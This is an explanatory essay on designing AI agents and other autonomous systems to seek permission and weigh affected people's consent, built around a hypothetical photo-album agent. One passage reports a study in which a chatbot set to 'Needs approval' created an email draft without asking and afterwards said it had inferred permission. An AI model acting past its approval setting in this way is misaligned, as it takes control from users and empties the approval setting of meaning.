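# Designing autonomous systems to ask permission and to use people's evaluations when their own judgement is in doubt

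## What it means for a system to ask before it acts

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing every step. Many such systems run from start to finish on their own, but a designer can also build one that stops at certain points to ask a person for permission to continue or for help judging its next action. Airliners had this design by the end of the 1980s. It now concerns far more people because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as sending messages or deleting files, as well as answering questions.

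In a hypothetical case, Alice asks her AI agent to tidy an album of holiday photographs that she shares with friends. The agent finds about 300 near-duplicates among 1,400 pictures and considers permanently deleting them and publishing the rest on a page that anyone can open. Alice didn't explicitly ask for either step. "Tidy" may well cover deleting the fifth copy of a sunset but hardly covers publishing, though an agent could reason that people tidy albums in order to show them. Publishing would also affect her friends, including Ben, who may not want strangers to see a picture of him asleep on a train with his mouth open.

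Alice is the user, the person who gives the system its task. Ben is an affected person, someone whose interests or rights an action affects, whether or not he uses the system. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, discusses almost the same situation, in which an agent posts a picture of its user with her friends, and argues that the agent needs the friends' consent as well as the user's. Much of the writing on agents leaves such people out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, and grade agents by the user's role, so their scale doesn't include people like Ben.

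### From language model to agent

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software carries out actions that some of that text requests. Developers give the model a description of the tools it can use, such as tools for listing the files in an album, deleting a file, or changing who can see it. When the model writes a request in the agreed form, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model stops to ask something. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools.

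This arrangement leaves a gap between the written request and the action, which designers can use in two ways. The surrounding program can hold every call to the delete tool until Alice presses a button. This check works regardless of what the model has concluded about her wishes, but it covers only the kinds of action that somebody thought to list. Alternatively, the model can write Alice a question instead of a tool call. It can do this in situations that no one foresaw, but it can also fail to ask.

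Neither mechanism depends on how capable the agent is. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, which they distinguish from what the agent can do. A program that runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy even if it can only call a calculator, and an agent with many tools has little autonomy if it consults its user before each step. Developers can therefore decide whether Alice's agent stops before the deletion, whatever its level of skill.

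### Four things the agent might seek

An agent that stops before acting may need to ask a clarification question, which is a request for a missing fact or preference. It might ask whether anyone has a backup of the album, or whether Alice kept the blurred version of the dinner picture because she had that one framed. The answers tell the agent more about the situation but don't change what it is authorized to do. If Alice replies that there is a backup, she has not yet told the agent to delete anything.

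Permission allows an agent to do a particular act or kind of act. When Alice grants it, she changes what the agent may do with the photographs, but nothing about the photographs themselves. Permission must also come from someone entitled to give it, so a stranger who could confirm that two files are identical still could not permit the agent to delete them.

The agent might instead show people a draft of the public page and ask what they think of it. Ben may find the train picture funny but say that the one of him in a hospital bed should stay private. From these evaluations, the agent learns something about the standard for showing such pictures that it could not have learned by inspecting the files. Ben's evaluation doesn't determine whether he gives permission, since he can like the page and still object that nobody asked him, or dislike it and let it go ahead for Alice's sake.

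Finally, the agent can hand the decision over, which computer scientists call deferral. It deals with the clear cases and leaves forty doubtful pictures in a folder for Alice to sort. She must then make each choice herself, which takes more effort than accepting or refusing a proposal. Deferral also helps only if she is well placed to choose, and Ben is better placed than she is to decide about the hospital picture.

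An agent that words its question carelessly can mistake information for permission. If it asks "Are these the duplicates?" and takes Alice's "yes" as permission to delete them, it has acted without permission, even though her answer was true.

The five roles that Feng and colleagues give the user correspond roughly to these requests. As an operator, the user makes the plan and the agent helps when asked. As a collaborator, she shares the work and can take over any part of it at any time. As a consultant, she gives preferences and direction to an agent that leads and that asks her for information only she has, such as a password. She may be unable to take control directly in this role. As an approver, she gives the go-ahead at certain points, and as an observer, she can do little more than watch.

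Later summaries differ on when the agent turns to the approver. In *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of definitions and benchmarks, it does so only when it meets a blocker that it cannot resolve. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), it does so in specified risk scenarios. The difference matters for the album because the tool works and the agent has access, so nothing blocks a permanent deletion. An agent that stops only when it is stuck would never ask Alice before deleting files permanently, the step she is most likely to regret.

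### Approval and veto

Here, a human in the loop is a person who must approve certain actions before the system can take them. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a paper on cooperation between people and machines, uses the phrase only for people who actively control the system in real time. Neither definition includes a person who watches a system that is already free to act, even if that person can step in.

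Engineers made this distinction long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and gave the field a ten-level scale of automation. The scale's wording has varied since. The table follows the version printed, after Sheridan, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), with the album added.

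| Level | What the machine does | What must happen before the photographs go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Alice finds and deletes them herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Alice chooses and deletes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Alice chooses and deletes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Alice carries it out |
| **5** | **Acts on its suggestion only if the person approves** | **Alice says yes** |
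| **6** | **Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time** | **The time runs out** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing; Alice learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Nothing; Alice learns of it if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Nothing; Alice may never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

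Levels 5 and 6 have nearly the same result when Alice is reading her messages, but they differ when she doesn't reply. If she is on a long flight, a level-5 agent waits for her answer and leaves the album untidy, while a level-6 agent treats her silence as permission and deletes 300 files.

However, a single number is too coarse for most systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. Alice's agent might scan the album and group similar pictures without consulting her, propose which copy of each to keep, and delete only with her approval. Most of the work would then be automatic, but Alice would still control the one step she cannot reverse.

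In aviation, the level-5 arrangement is called management by consent. As Billings (1991) describes it in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the pilots give the automation its goals and it then works by itself, but it needs their consent before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The earliest example he knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. Under the alternative, management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless a pilot objects.

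Billings favoured further work on the consent design because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and gives them a chance to stop it. He also expected it to matter more once "smart" systems began to advise or decide, since requiring consent limits their influence while people are still learning how far to trust them. But he warned that the consent had to be informed, and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Later experiments with pilots confirmed this worry. Designers could not cure inattention by adding tasks just to check that pilots were still attentive, because pilots resent such tasks and find ways round them. In the cockpit, "consent" means little more than approval, whereas consent in the moral sense is permission given under conditions that make it valid, such as knowledge, freedom and competence.

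Billings records one approach to deciding which actions should wait for approval. The makers of another airliner, the MD-11, declined to fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. Billings suggested that some of the pilots' actions might need confirmation too, and cited two cases in which crews cut the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off, believing they were operating the electronic engine controls.

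The rule about irreversible tasks fits the album well, and it shows that a designer can sometimes remove the need to ask by making an action reversible. If "delete" moves the pictures to a bin that keeps them for thirty days, the agent can reasonably act first and tell Alice afterwards. Publication can't be undone in the same way, because Alice can take the page down but cannot recall the copies that strangers have made of the pictures of Ben.

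The case for management by exception is that approval takes time and attention, which people should reserve for where they are needed. Dekker and Woods trace the idea to factory management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They tested it on a proposed system of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the system's rules and then worked through simulated incidents. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify taking back authority they had given away, while those who waited for evidence had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. An automatic alarm did not solve the problem, because its designers had to fix a threshold in advance and typically set it too early or too late.

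Those controllers were supervising human crews in a system that did not yet exist, so the result applies to software agents only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Alice, watching file names scroll past, could stop the agent at the first doubtful deletion, but that deletion may turn out to be a sensible choice between two copies. If she waits until a pattern of bad choices is clear, the agent will already have deleted those pictures. A veto is only as useful as the person's chance of seeing what is wrong in time, and Dekker and Woods complain that the ten-level list leaves out how she is to judge that.

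### Where people's judgements can enter

People's judgements can shape what an agent does at four points, and approval at the last moment is only one of them. The earliest is training, when developers commonly ask people to compare or rate a model's outputs and then adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. This can give the model a general tendency to be careful with other people's pictures. But the raters have never seen Alice's album and do not know Ben, and a general tendency does not guarantee that the model will be careful in a particular case.

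Someone can also set a standing rule before the agent starts work, permitting or banning a whole kind of action, for example "never publish pictures of other people". A developer can impose one rule on all users or let each user choose. To show the problem with uniform rules, Michael and Roesner describe one that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and would still let the agent send the details of a traveller who never wants them sent. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems in which individual users' permissions govern the agent. Six let the user write the rules in ordinary language, and five others predict the rules from the context, including the user's request. Prediction saves Alice the work of writing rules, but the system has to guess what "tidy" allows.

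People know most about a case at the moment of action, when they can look at the actual files and page, but asking them then means interrupting them each time. Only three of the 21 proposals rely on the user to decide such cases as they arise, whereas four of the five commercial products that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 did so at least some of the time. A system may also act without asking even when it is set to require approval. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and watched it create an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. The setting's label described level 5 on the ten-level scale, but the chatbot acted at level 7 or above.

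Feedback comes last, after the agent has acted. By then people know how things turned out, and their reactions can correct the agent's later behaviour, but can't restore a permanently deleted photograph. Feedback includes changing or withdrawing a permission, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow, by Michael and Roesner's count. Two others turn each decision to allow or refuse an action into a rule for the future, and the user can't prevent or undo this. If Alice let such an agent publish one picture of a beach, it could then publish the next one, which has Ben in it, without asking her.

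## When an answer counts as consent

Alice's ability to permit a deletion is what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change someone else's duties by deciding to. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone late for a flight who asks to borrow a car. The owner has a right that nobody take the car, and everyone else has a matching duty to leave it alone. By consenting, the owner waives that right for this borrower, who may now take the car without wronging the owner.

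The power has limits. If the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car, borrowing it may still be wrong, because consent removes one objection and leaves any others standing. And unless Ben has authorised her, Alice cannot release the agent from whatever duties it has towards him. (Anyone who doubts that software has duties can read these as duties of the people who build and run it.)

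### A decision or a communication

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. On the mental view, she consents by making a decision, whether or not she tells anyone. Alexander (2014) holds in *The Ontology of Consent* that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that words or gestures are only evidence of it. On the behavioural view, a private decision changes nothing until she expresses it. Dougherty (2019) defends a version of this view in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that always requires public behaviour, and requires communication when the stakes are high. Both camps agree that a promise binds only once the other person hears it, but Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) deny in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that the same is true of consent.

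The behavioural view has trouble with people who decide to consent but cannot communicate their decision. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. If consent requires communication, the son still commits theft, even though the money was the father's to give. Renzo concedes that some people will say the father forgives his son rather than consents.

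The mental view has trouble with unexpressed willingness. Ichikawa (2022) retells a case in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, a review of Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent*. An anarchist is happy for others to use his property but has never told anyone, and a stranger breaks into his car and takes it for a drive. Dougherty concludes that the stranger acted without consent. A defender of the mental view can reply that being willing differs from having decided to waive a right, but must then explain when willingness becomes such a decision.

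Alexander distinguishes doing wrong from being culpable. In Singh's summary, a person does wrong by causing harm without the required consent, and is culpable if he acts without believing he has it. Dougherty quotes Alexander's example, in which Jane leaves a lawn mower in her drive, intending never to reclaim it, and Jim takes it, believing it is still hers. Jim steals nothing, because the mower no longer has an owner, but he is culpable because he tried to steal.

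The same split can occur with the album. If Alice has privately decided that the duplicates can go, and the agent deletes them without any sign of this, on Alexander's account it has not wronged her, though it acted as recklessly as if she had wanted to keep them. If her nephew picks up her phone and taps "Allow", the agent has good evidence that she consented when it deletes the files, but Alice is still wronged. Dougherty would say that deleting the files without a word from her is impermissible even if she wanted them gone, but much less bad than deleting them against her will.

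Renzo takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a decision is enough for consent, but that the consent is defective unless the other person was responding to signs of that decision. Someone who acts on defective consent may owe an apology or an explanation. Renzo tests this on a case by Mollie Gerver, in which Katya wants to prop up an absent neighbour's porch before a hurricane and infers that he would want her to enter his property. She may well be right to go in, but Renzo denies that she has the neighbour's full consent, because she would have drawn the same inference if he had decided, on a whim, to refuse. Renzo maintains this even if such inferences would be more accurate in the long run than reading signs, because he thinks respecting people's decisions matters more than guessing them correctly.

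An agent that infers permission by interpreting Alice's request is responding to something she did. If it instead predicts her answer from what similar users usually allow, it would make the same prediction whatever she had decided today.

### Singh's nine criteria

Singh's criteria for valid consent require both an outward act and a state of mind, so a designer can use them without settling the dispute over which one constitutes consent. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can challenge an utterance on three grounds: whether it is true, whether the speaker has the right beliefs and intentions, and whether the social context justifies it.

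*Visibility* means that others can observe the consent. Alice's silent decision doesn't meet this condition, and neither does her silence on a long flight while a veto period runs out. But Dougherty allows that an owner indicates she has given up a lost object if she fails to claim it for long enough when she reasonably could have. Alice's silence after a month's notice that she has certainly seen is therefore better evidence of consent than her silence during a ten-minute timer.

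*Free will* means that nobody coerces her. On the standard view that Renzo reports, coercion involves a threat to make someone worse off unless she complies. A photo service that threatened to erase Alice's whole album unless she let its agent publish part of it would be coercing her. A service that only declined to tidy albums for people who refuse would leave her with a less attractive choice, but would not threaten her. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, defines coercion more widely, as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. By that definition, the second service might also coerce Alice if she had nowhere else to keep her pictures.

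*Truth* means that her beliefs are true and complete. Suppose Alice agrees to the deletion because she thinks the album is backed up, but the backup stopped working a year ago. Nobody deceived her, but she agreed to something much riskier than she thought. "Complete" cannot mean knowing every fact about 300 files. Alexander calls the question of how much a person must know difficult and undertheorised.

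*Capacity* means that the user is mentally fit to decide. She lacks it if the request arrives while she is coming round from an anaesthetic. *Cognition* means that she believes she is consenting and intends to. If she taps "Clean up" expecting a preview, she has capacity but lacks cognition, because she did not intend to permit anything.

*Attention* means that Alice actually uses her faculties. If she doesn't read a box and just presses the button most likely to remove it, one could argue that she knowingly gave up her chance to read, as people do when they sign a contract unread. Singh's criteria don't accept this argument because they require full attention, but read strictly, they would also invalidate many everyday approvals. Researchers can measure how often people approve without looking.

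*Statutes* are legal criteria such as age, and Singh extends the term to include the rules of the group or system the agent works in. A twelve-year-old's consent might not meet these criteria, and neither might Alice's if the album belonged to a club whose rules require two officers to approve anything made public.

The *power* condition requires that the person seeking consent not subjugate the person giving it. Suppose Alice's employer requires her to use this agent for the firm's event photographs. She can refuse each request, but then her work won't get done and her manager will ask why. Nobody threatens her when the box appears, but she has no real alternative. Singh notes that legal consent depends mainly on what the consenter said, and asks whether consent is right if it comes from someone desperate. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, goes further and holds that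 a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice played a suitable part in causing it, which means even enthusiastic consent could be suspect.

*Honesty* means that the person asking does not mislead. A box that reads "Free up space?" above a button that permanently deletes 300 pictures is misleading, even if every word on it is accurate. The user ends up with a false belief, as with the broken backup, but this time the designer caused it and could have prevented it. Jenkins and colleagues define manipulation as covertly undermining someone's decision-making, often by exploiting a vulnerability. A truthful request would fit that definition if an agent sent it at midnight because Alice usually agrees to things then.

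Singh sets no thresholds for these criteria, and an agent can check few of them. It can record Alice's tap, word the question fairly and look up some of the rules, but it cannot tell whether she read the box or what she believed. A designer can still make a valid answer more likely by showing her the 300 pictures on a page that states that nobody can recover them. This would help with truth, cognition and attention, but it would not change Alice's position with her employer.

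### What a yes covers, and for how long

Valid consent covers only some acts. Ichikawa sets out a test from Dougherty's book for deciding which ones. An act falls within a person's consent if she has given consent and not revoked it, the available evidence sufficiently supports the view that she meant her consent to cover that act, and the evidence would still do so after the other party had made the checks it ought to make.

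By this test, "tidy the album" covers moving the duplicates to a bin, since people commonly use "tidy" that way. It probably doesn't cover permanent deletion, because Alice's request is some evidence that she wants the spare copies out of sight, but hardly any that she wants them unrecoverable. A message from last week saying "get rid of the spares for good" would change that, unless a reasonable check would also find her note about the blurred dinner picture.

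Ichikawa objects that the test treats having consent as the same thing as being able to tell that one has it. Suppose a friend asks to use someone's back yard, and the owner agrees, but a passing train drowns out the reply. On Dougherty's test the friend lacks consent, because the evidence leaves room for doubt. Ichikawa thinks that the owner did consent, and that the friend has a separate duty to check. The test also lets consent expand while the consenter does nothing. If a doctor studies how a patient speaks and becomes sure what a hesitant remark meant, the patient's consent would then cover a biopsy that it didn't cover before.

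On both accounts, an agent should check what Alice meant before deleting the files. The accounts differ if it deletes them without checking and Alice did mean it to. By Dougherty's test, the agent acted without consent, whereas Ichikawa would say it had consent but was careless. Ichikawa's description seems closer to the complaint Alice would have, that the agent took a risk with her pictures.

Access to a tool does not settle the scope of consent either. Alice may have let the agent delete files months ago for a different job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, also limits delegated authority. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026)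 applies those limits to AI agents and argues that an agent would wrong its user if it used its access to collect training data for the company that made its model, because the user never delegated that task.

Plans also change after the user has agreed to them. Suppose Alice approves moving the duplicates to the bin, but the bin is full, and the agent considers sending them to an outside storage company instead. The goal is the same, but another company would hold her pictures. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant keeps the address, although the user might have preferred to deal only with the second. They argue that the usual model of consent, a single event for a stated purpose, does not fit tasks with retries and fallbacks. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that an agent's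 boundaries should stay in place when its plan changes. Alice's approval therefore still covers a change in the order of the work, but not a change in who receives the pictures or whether she can get them back.

Alice can also withdraw her permission. Renzo argues that nobody can revoke consent to something that has already happened, because the consenter could then make permitted acts wrong afterwards, leaving people no fair chance of acting rightly. If she withdraws permission for the public page, the agent did nothing wrong by publishing it yesterday, but it must take the page down and make no more copies.

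Withdrawing consent may achieve little once others have the data. Jenkins and colleagues point out that when one agent has passed work to another, the second may carry on as if the user still consented, and later recipients may already have stored what they received. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) adds that systems which generate images or text can produce endless new material from someone's personal data, including for uses that nobody could have described when that person agreed. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined give users continuing control over permissions, but changing a permission affects only what the user's own agent does next. It is therefore most useful to ask just before data leave the user's control.

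### Why notice and choice failed

Software companies have long asked users for consent, mostly with discouraging results. Singh traces their practice to Alan Westin's work on privacy in 1967 and the doctrine of notice and choice. Under this doctrine, an organisation respects someone's privacy if it tells her what information it will collect, store, use or share, and asks her to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. It is the basis for the licences users must accept before opening a program and the banners where they accept or refuse tracking by a website.

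Singh reviews several criticisms that privacy scholars have made of notice and choice. People cannot work out how companies will combine and analyse their information. A general notice also hides the setting in which information will be used, so facts a person shared in one part of her life turn up in another she thought was separate. The terms are complex and non-negotiable, so people accept whatever is offered. Jenkins and colleagues add that cookie banners have produced habituation instead of informed consent. Of the nine criteria, notice and choice satisfies little beyond visibility.

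One reply is that asking can still work if companies make the requests shorter, rarer and better timed. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes an assistant that predicts which data a user would let an agent see, and reports that it can substantially reduce how many decisions she has to make. She would still decide when the assistant's confidence is low, and could correct the assistant or revoke a permission. The same study found that users were much less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. Jenkins and colleagues discuss agents that ask only when they depart from an expected path, and suggest that for the most sensitive decisions the user should prove who she is instead of tapping yes. They regard the threshold for asking as an open question.

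These changes would address some of the criticisms. Alice is more likely to read one question about 300 named files than forty questions about folders, and a request at the moment of publication shows her the setting that a general notice hides. But a brief question leaves out facts that she may need, and better wording or timing would not let her negotiate the terms or foresee uses that the company itself cannot foresee.

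When an assistant correctly predicts that Alice would allow something, she doesn't have to decide, and by Renzo's standard the agent then acts without her full consent. That may be acceptable for a thumbnail, and Alice could agree in advance to let the assistant decide such things. But a low number of requests doesn't show that a system has obtained better consent, because it may have obtained less. Michael and Roesner find a similar trade-off in commercial products, where the main alternative to constant requests is to let an AI model judge what is allowed, which users cannot always control.

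### Asking when every fact is known

Suppose the agent knows that the 300 pictures are duplicates, that the backup works and that Alice wants the spares gone. It has nothing left to clarify, but it may still need permission.

Renzo explains why with two imaginary devices. The first reliably detects what people want, such as a car owner's wish for a friend to use the car. The friend still isn't permitted to take it, because the owner can want something and decide not to allow it. The second device detects the decision to waive the right. Renzo sees nothing wrong with taking the car once this device lights up, even though the owner has said nothing. The first device therefore leaves out a decision rather than a further fact about the owner's wishes, and the friend or an agent has nothing to discover until the owner makes that decision.

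This matters even when nobody is harmed. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses Arthur Ripstein's example of a man who lets himself into a stranger's house without damaging the lock, naps in the bed wearing lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything clean. He does no harm, yet most people think he wrongs the owner. David Owens explains this by people's interest in controlling whether an act wrongs them, which is separate from any interest in whether the act happens. Healey replies that this only names what needs explaining, since it doesn't show how such control makes anyone's life better. On the indirect explanation Healey prefers, people's interests in privacy and autonomy justify a general rule against using their beds uninvited, and someone who breaks the rule wrongs them even on an occasion when no interest suffers. An agent that deletes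 Alice's files without asking could wrong her in this way, however well it judged her wishes.

The objection is that asking then adds only delay. If Alice would certainly say yes because she wants the space and will never look at the spares, those reasons already support deleting the files, and her answer seems to add nothing. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives a closely related argument about an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors say they may treat her because she would have consented. But she would have consented because she wants to live, and that reason seems to justify the transfusion by itself, so the imagined consent adds no further justification.

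The argument is harder to apply to Alice, who is conscious and reachable by phone. Enoch also describes an opposite worry about imagined consent: a power, such as the power to consent, has its effect only when somebody uses it. A runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. Enoch thinks imagined consent can serve one part of autonomy, roughly that a person's life should fit her deepest commitments, but not sovereignty, roughly that she has the final say. An agent that predicts Alice perfectly could arrange the album exactly as she would wish and still leave her without the final say over it.

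Asking may have value too. *Consent Interaction and the Value of Shared Understanding* criticises the idea that consent is only a gate that a person opens or shuts, because how people secure control over their lives also affects their relationships. This seems a stronger reason for Alice to ask Ben about his picture than for a program to ask Alice about a duplicate.

The objection is therefore strongest where the decision is trivial or waiting would do harm. If the album will vanish at midnight and Alice is unreachable, the agent may be right to copy it to another service and explain later, as Katya may be right to save the porch. In ordinary cases Alice can avoid the delay by permitting the agent in advance to delete any exact duplicate it has backed up. The agent then has her actual permission to delete the next one immediately.

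## Whose permission is needed when others are affected

Alice can permit her agent to delete her own duplicate photos, but making an album public also exposes Ben. Singh holds that, ideally, "any party affected adversely, or potentially so, must consent" to what the agent does. This would let each affected person refuse, so it is stronger than political theorists' all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it, though that say may be only one vote among many.

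The argument for it has three premises:

1. An act that may harm a person's interests requires that person's consent.
2. The user cannot give this consent on anyone else's behalf.
3. The agent can find out who these people are and ask them.

If all three are true, the agent should ask everyone concerned and go ahead only if they all agree. If only the first two are true, the agent needs consent it cannot get, so it must not act at all. Anyone who thinks an agent may sometimes act without asking everyone must therefore reject or narrow one of the first two.

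### Testing the premises

The first premise is too broad. Suppose Alice's agent books the last table at a restaurant and another family has to eat at home. The family is worse off, but it had no right to the table, so the agent didn't need its consent. The premise is also too narrow, because it leaves out harmless wrongs such as the nap in a stranger's bed. Consent works by waiving a right, so a better premise is that an act requires a person's consent if it would infringe that person's rights without it.

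This version would be harder for an agent to apply. It can estimate whether a picture will embarrass Ben, but whether he has a right to keep it private depends on the law, what his friends expect of one another, and disputed moral questions. Singh suggests the agent may have a fiduciary duty towards Alice's friends (roughly, a duty to look after their interests), which would reflect her own duty not to exploit them. That would protect Ben, but not a stranger sitting behind him.

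The second premise is stronger. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that continuously sense their surroundings, points out that an agent's user cannot consent for the colleagues, relatives, visitors or bystanders the agent also perceives. There are exceptions. Ben can let Alice post whatever she likes of him, and parents usually decide for a small child.

Current software makes it easy to overlook this premise. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, chat systems typically put all human input into a single "user" role, and developers train the model to respond to that user. If Alice pastes in a message from Ben that reads "leave me out of it", the model receives it as part of her input. Unless a developer has added a separate record of who may permit what, the program doesn't mark the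 message as a refusal from someone entitled to refuse.

The third premise fails most often. "You cannot get individual consent for every single person," a practitioner says in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025). Asking can also do harm. To contact the stranger behind Ben, the agent might have to run face recognition on someone who never agreed to that either. If it asks the whole group whether Ben's hospital picture may go on the page, it reveals that he was in hospital.

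### Friends, bystanders and road users

The premises hold best for Alice's friends because there are few of them, she knows how to reach them, and the page can wait until they reply. The agent can send each friend the pictures they appear in and ask only about those. If Ben refuses, it can leave his pictures out, crop him from a group shot or restrict the page to people who were on the holiday. His refusal has little effect on the others because the agent can separate his part of the album from theirs.

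Asking people whom a device records in passing is much harder. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes consent mechanisms that mainly serve the wearer, and treats negotiation with bystanders as a separate design problem. Bystanders usually get only a recording light. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analysed YouTube videos in which wearers of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses found the white light too faint in daylight and noted that people expect a red one. Even a bright red light would only notify people that they are being recorded, and a passenger who sees it on a crowded bus can't refuse except by getting off.

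Designers can make the recording less intrusive instead. In a study reported in the survey, 150 people judged such devices from videos and favoured speech-triggered recording over continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear. Less intrusive recording gives bystanders less to object to, but it doesn't let them choose whether to be recorded.

An agent that reads its user's messages gives other people no sign that it is doing so. Chen and colleagues describe how agents with access to someone's emails, calendar and documents can combine scattered details into sensitive inferences about other people. For example, Alice's agent could see a cancelled trip and a question about visiting hours, infer that Ben is ill, and mention his illness to a restaurant when it changes a booking. Alice could hardly use email if her agent needed Ben's consent to read each message that names him.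 But the agent could reasonably ask Ben before sharing the inference, or keep it to itself.

Few researchers have built systems that consult bystanders. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found 118 risks that arise when an assistant designed for one user involves other people. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of these risks and only proposed one for another 70. The studies recorded no response to the remaining 16. These figures count what researchers have written about and don't measure how often the harms occur. The working systems that deal with consent mostly filter out bystanders' voices or crop bystanders out of images. One system, for shared virtual and augmented reality, crops the camera's images and then asks the user, rather than bystanders, to confirm before it uploads them. Asking bystanders in real time, or letting them opt out, appears in the review only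 as a proposal.

Two camera systems come closer to asking bystanders for permission. *I-Pic*, a software platform whose designers began with a user study, lets people choose in advance whether cameras may capture them in a given setting, such as at work or among friends. Short-range radio broadcasts the choice, and compatible cameras edit their pictures to match. Help Net Security's *What if your face could say "don't record me"?* describes BLINDSPOT, from the University of California, Irvine, which lets bystanders signal their preferences to nearby cameras without registering their identity or uploading their faces. Both systems send the camera a standing preference instead of asking the person each time, which is probably the only practical method in a busy street. BLINDSPOT's designers evaluated a prototype on a Google Pixel phone, but that test cannot show whether strangers would use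 the signal or whether other manufacturers would honour it.

Road users are a harder case still, because a driverless car exposes everyone it passes to a very small risk of injury and nobody can list those people before the journey. The third premise is therefore plainly false. The first premise holds only if a tiny risk infringes a right, in which case ordinary drivers also infringe the rights of everyone they pass. Most people would say instead that road users have a right against unreasonable risk. Someone then has to decide which risks are reasonable, and individual consent cannot settle that.

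### The veto problem

If an act needs everyone's consent, any one person can block it, however many others would benefit. Unanimous consent also quickly becomes less likely as the group grows. If each of *n* people agrees with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that they all agree is *p*ⁿ. For ten friends who are each 95 per cent likely to agree, that is about 60 per cent. For 10,000 pedestrians who are each 99.9 per cent likely to agree, it is about one in 22,000.

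If every resident had to consent, someone who doesn't mind driverless cars could still refuse in order to be paid for agreeing. And if driverless cars turned out to kill fewer people than human drivers do, a single veto would leave everyone else exposed to a greater danger that nobody had asked them to accept. When every available option, including changing nothing, may harm someone who has not agreed to it, a rule of unanimous consent forbids them all.

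A bargaining experiment suggests that individual control can leave a group worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three trading games in groups of three, with an AI system that advised them, coached them or traded on their behalf. The system's proposals created more total gain than people's own proposals. Delegating had an advantage because players who received the proposals as advice or coaching often changed or ignored them, and drifted back to the trades people ordinarily make.

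The score in those games measured everything that mattered, but that isn't true of the album, where Ben's control over the hospital picture is also at stake. It would be odd to count his refusal as a loss of efficiency. A right over one's own picture gives a person a veto. A veto becomes a problem when each person's stake is slight and nobody can exempt the person who refuses, as with cars on a public road.

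### What could replace actual consent

One substitute is hypothetical consent, which asks whether road users would agree if they knew the facts. The designer has to decide how well informed and how selfish these imagined people are, and the answer may depend more on those assumptions than on the actual road users. In terms of Enoch's distinction, hypothetical consent doesn't give people the final say, and with a crowd the designer doesn't know their deepest commitments either. The agent can message Ben, so it should ask him instead of imagining his answer.

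The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test is whether people could reasonably reject the principle that permits an act. It compares the objections individuals would have to permitting something with those they would have to forbidding it. Ben has a serious objection to a principle that lets friends publish pictures of him in hospital, while Alice's only objection to the opposite principle is that her album would be incomplete, so the test protects him. If he objects to a harmless beach picture because he dislikes his hat, the objection may be unreasonable, and then the test would not protect him. He could still refuse if his actual consent were required.

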